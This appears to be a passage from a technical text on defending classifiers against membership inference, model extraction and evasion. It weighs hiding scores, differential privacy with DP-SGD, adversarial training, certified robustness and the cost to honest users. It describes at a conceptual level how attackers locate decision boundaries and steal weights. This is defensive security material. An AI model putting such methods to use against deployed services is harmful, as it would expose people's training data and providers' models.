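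The risk of being flagged strengthens the case for hiding scores in such systems. An attacker who sees only labels must cross the boundary to locate it, whereas one who sees exact scores could watch a permitted image's score approach the threshold and stop before the classifier flags anything. All the attacks Debenedetti and colleagues tested were label-only, so their results do not show how many flagged queries an attacker could avoid by seeing scores.

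### Differentially private training

Defenses that alter scores are still failing. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Luo and Guo, 2026) shows that adaptive attacks can bypass even the leading defense of this kind that a provider can add to a trained model. Differential privacy instead limits what the model can learn about any single training record.

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

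P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding one person's record can make any outcome of training at most 2.72 times as likely.

The inequality limits membership inference. If S is the set of models that would lead an attacker to declare the record a member, the attack's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members. LiRA identified 27.6% at that false-positive rate on an undefended CIFAR-100 model.

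The guarantee holds for every form of output because of a property called post-processing. After training, the service computes its answers from the model without using the training data again. Any series of answers corresponds to the set of models that would produce it, and the inequality already covers that set. The bound still holds if the service or the attacker adds randomness that does not depend on the training data. The provider could return full logits, or even publish the weights, without weakening the guarantee.

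In DP-SGD, the usual training method, the provider computes a separate gradient for each record in a batch, shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, adds Gaussian noise to the sum and then updates the weights. Shortening the gradients limits how far any single record can move the weights, and the noise hides the movement that remains. The noise also hides useful patterns, especially rare ones. The same noise matters less with larger batches, because the provider divides it by the number of records.

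Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared this method with common ways of reducing overfitting on CIFAR-10 models trained on 2,500 images. With most of them, even the gap attack reached at least 60% accuracy. Only differential privacy and strong L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, consistently reduced what attackers could learn. Both also protected outliers, the unusual records that are easiest to identify.

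Both methods made the models much less accurate on new images, because they stopped the models from learning enough. To match the accuracy of an undefended model, Choquette-Choo and colleagues had to raise ε above 100. The bound then allows an outcome to become more than 10^43 times as likely, which is no meaningful limit, although real attacks may fall well short of it.

Combining differential privacy with transfer learning gave the best compromise between privacy and accuracy. The provider first trains a network on data that is not private, then adapts it to the private records with DP-SGD. This reduced leakage and lowered accuracy only slightly, but it requires suitable public data. Without such data, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, gave a better compromise than the other methods.

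Strong L2 regularization offers no privacy guarantee comparable to that of differential privacy. It adds a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector to the training loss, which penalizes the large weights the model would need to become very confident about individual records. The 2026 reassessment of LiRA described earlier supports the general approach, because the attack's success depended strongly on how much lower the loss was on training records than on new ones.

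Differential privacy does not prevent extraction. If the lender in the earlier example trained its model this way, the weights might be 2.9 and −1.8 instead of 3 and −2, but a thief could still recover them with three queries that return exact scores. By the post-processing property, the stolen copy would also be differentially private, so the thief could learn little from it about any one applicant. The guarantee weakens for someone who contributed several records. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, ten photographs of the same person raise the limit from e^1 to e^10, or about 22,000.

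### Training against altered inputs

Evasion needs a different defense, because a model that hides its training records can still have a decision boundary close to ordinary inputs. Adversarial training moves the boundary away. At each step, the provider searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's loss on a training record, then trains on the altered record with its correct label:

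minimize over w: average of max over |u| ≤ r of L(x + u, y; w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, y for the correct label, u for the alteration and r for its maximum size. An attacker who sees every score, or even the weights, has fewer small alterations left to find.

Ali and colleagues call adversarial training the most successful defense against both white-box and black-box attacks, but say robustness still has to improve. It also requires much more computation, about 11 times as many gradient calculations as usual if finding each altered training input takes ten. Robust models usually lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs too.

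Training a model to resist adversarial examples can also make membership inference easier, according to a 2019 study by Song and colleagues that Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite. A plausible reason is that this training pushes the decision boundary further from the training records than from new ones, and a label-only attacker can measure that difference.

Certified robustness is proved rather than tested. A service can get such a proof by using the method of Cohen and colleagues described earlier, which returns the most common label among noisy copies of the input. If the noise level is 0.5 and 84% of copies are labeled "dog", no alteration with an ℓ2 length below about 0.5 can change the answer. This holds however many queries the attacker makes and whatever scores the attacker sees.

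However, the certified distance is small for large images. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, alters each value by about a third of one brightness level, while attackers in the ℓ∞ tests could change every value by about 13 levels. The service also has to run the model many times for each answer. Adding more noise gives a larger certified distance but makes the images harder to classify.

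### What honest users lose

Users need scores to decide which answers to trust. For that purpose, the scores should be calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. Without scores, users cannot check calibration or correct for an overconfident model.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to classify 1,000 scans, and a doctor has time to check 100 of the results. The model gives 900 scans a score of 0.99 and the other 100 a score of 0.60. If the scores are calibrated, the first group contains about nine errors and the second about 40. With scores, the doctor can check the 100 lower-scoring scans and find about 40 of the 49 errors. With labels alone, the doctor has to choose scans at random and finds about five.

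The clinic could estimate its own scores by sending 400 noisy copies of every scan, as an attacker would, but that would take 400,000 queries. An attacker needs the extra queries only for the few inputs that matter to the attack, whereas hiding scores affects honest users on every query.

Rounding scores to one decimal would preserve the doctor's shortlist in this example, since the two groups' scores would become 1.0 and 0.6. It would make attacks somewhat harder, although attackers can recover much of the lost detail by averaging. Customers who set precise thresholds or combine several models would lose more than the doctor.

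The case for hiding scores is strongest when the model is meant to catch the people submitting inputs. Someone uploading a photograph to a social network rarely needs to know how close it came to being blocked, and an attacker there has strong reason to avoid flagged queries. The platform's moderators can still use the scores to decide which images to check first. A company that sells classifications to clinics or developers has a weaker case for hiding scores, because its customers need them and an attacker can buy the same access.
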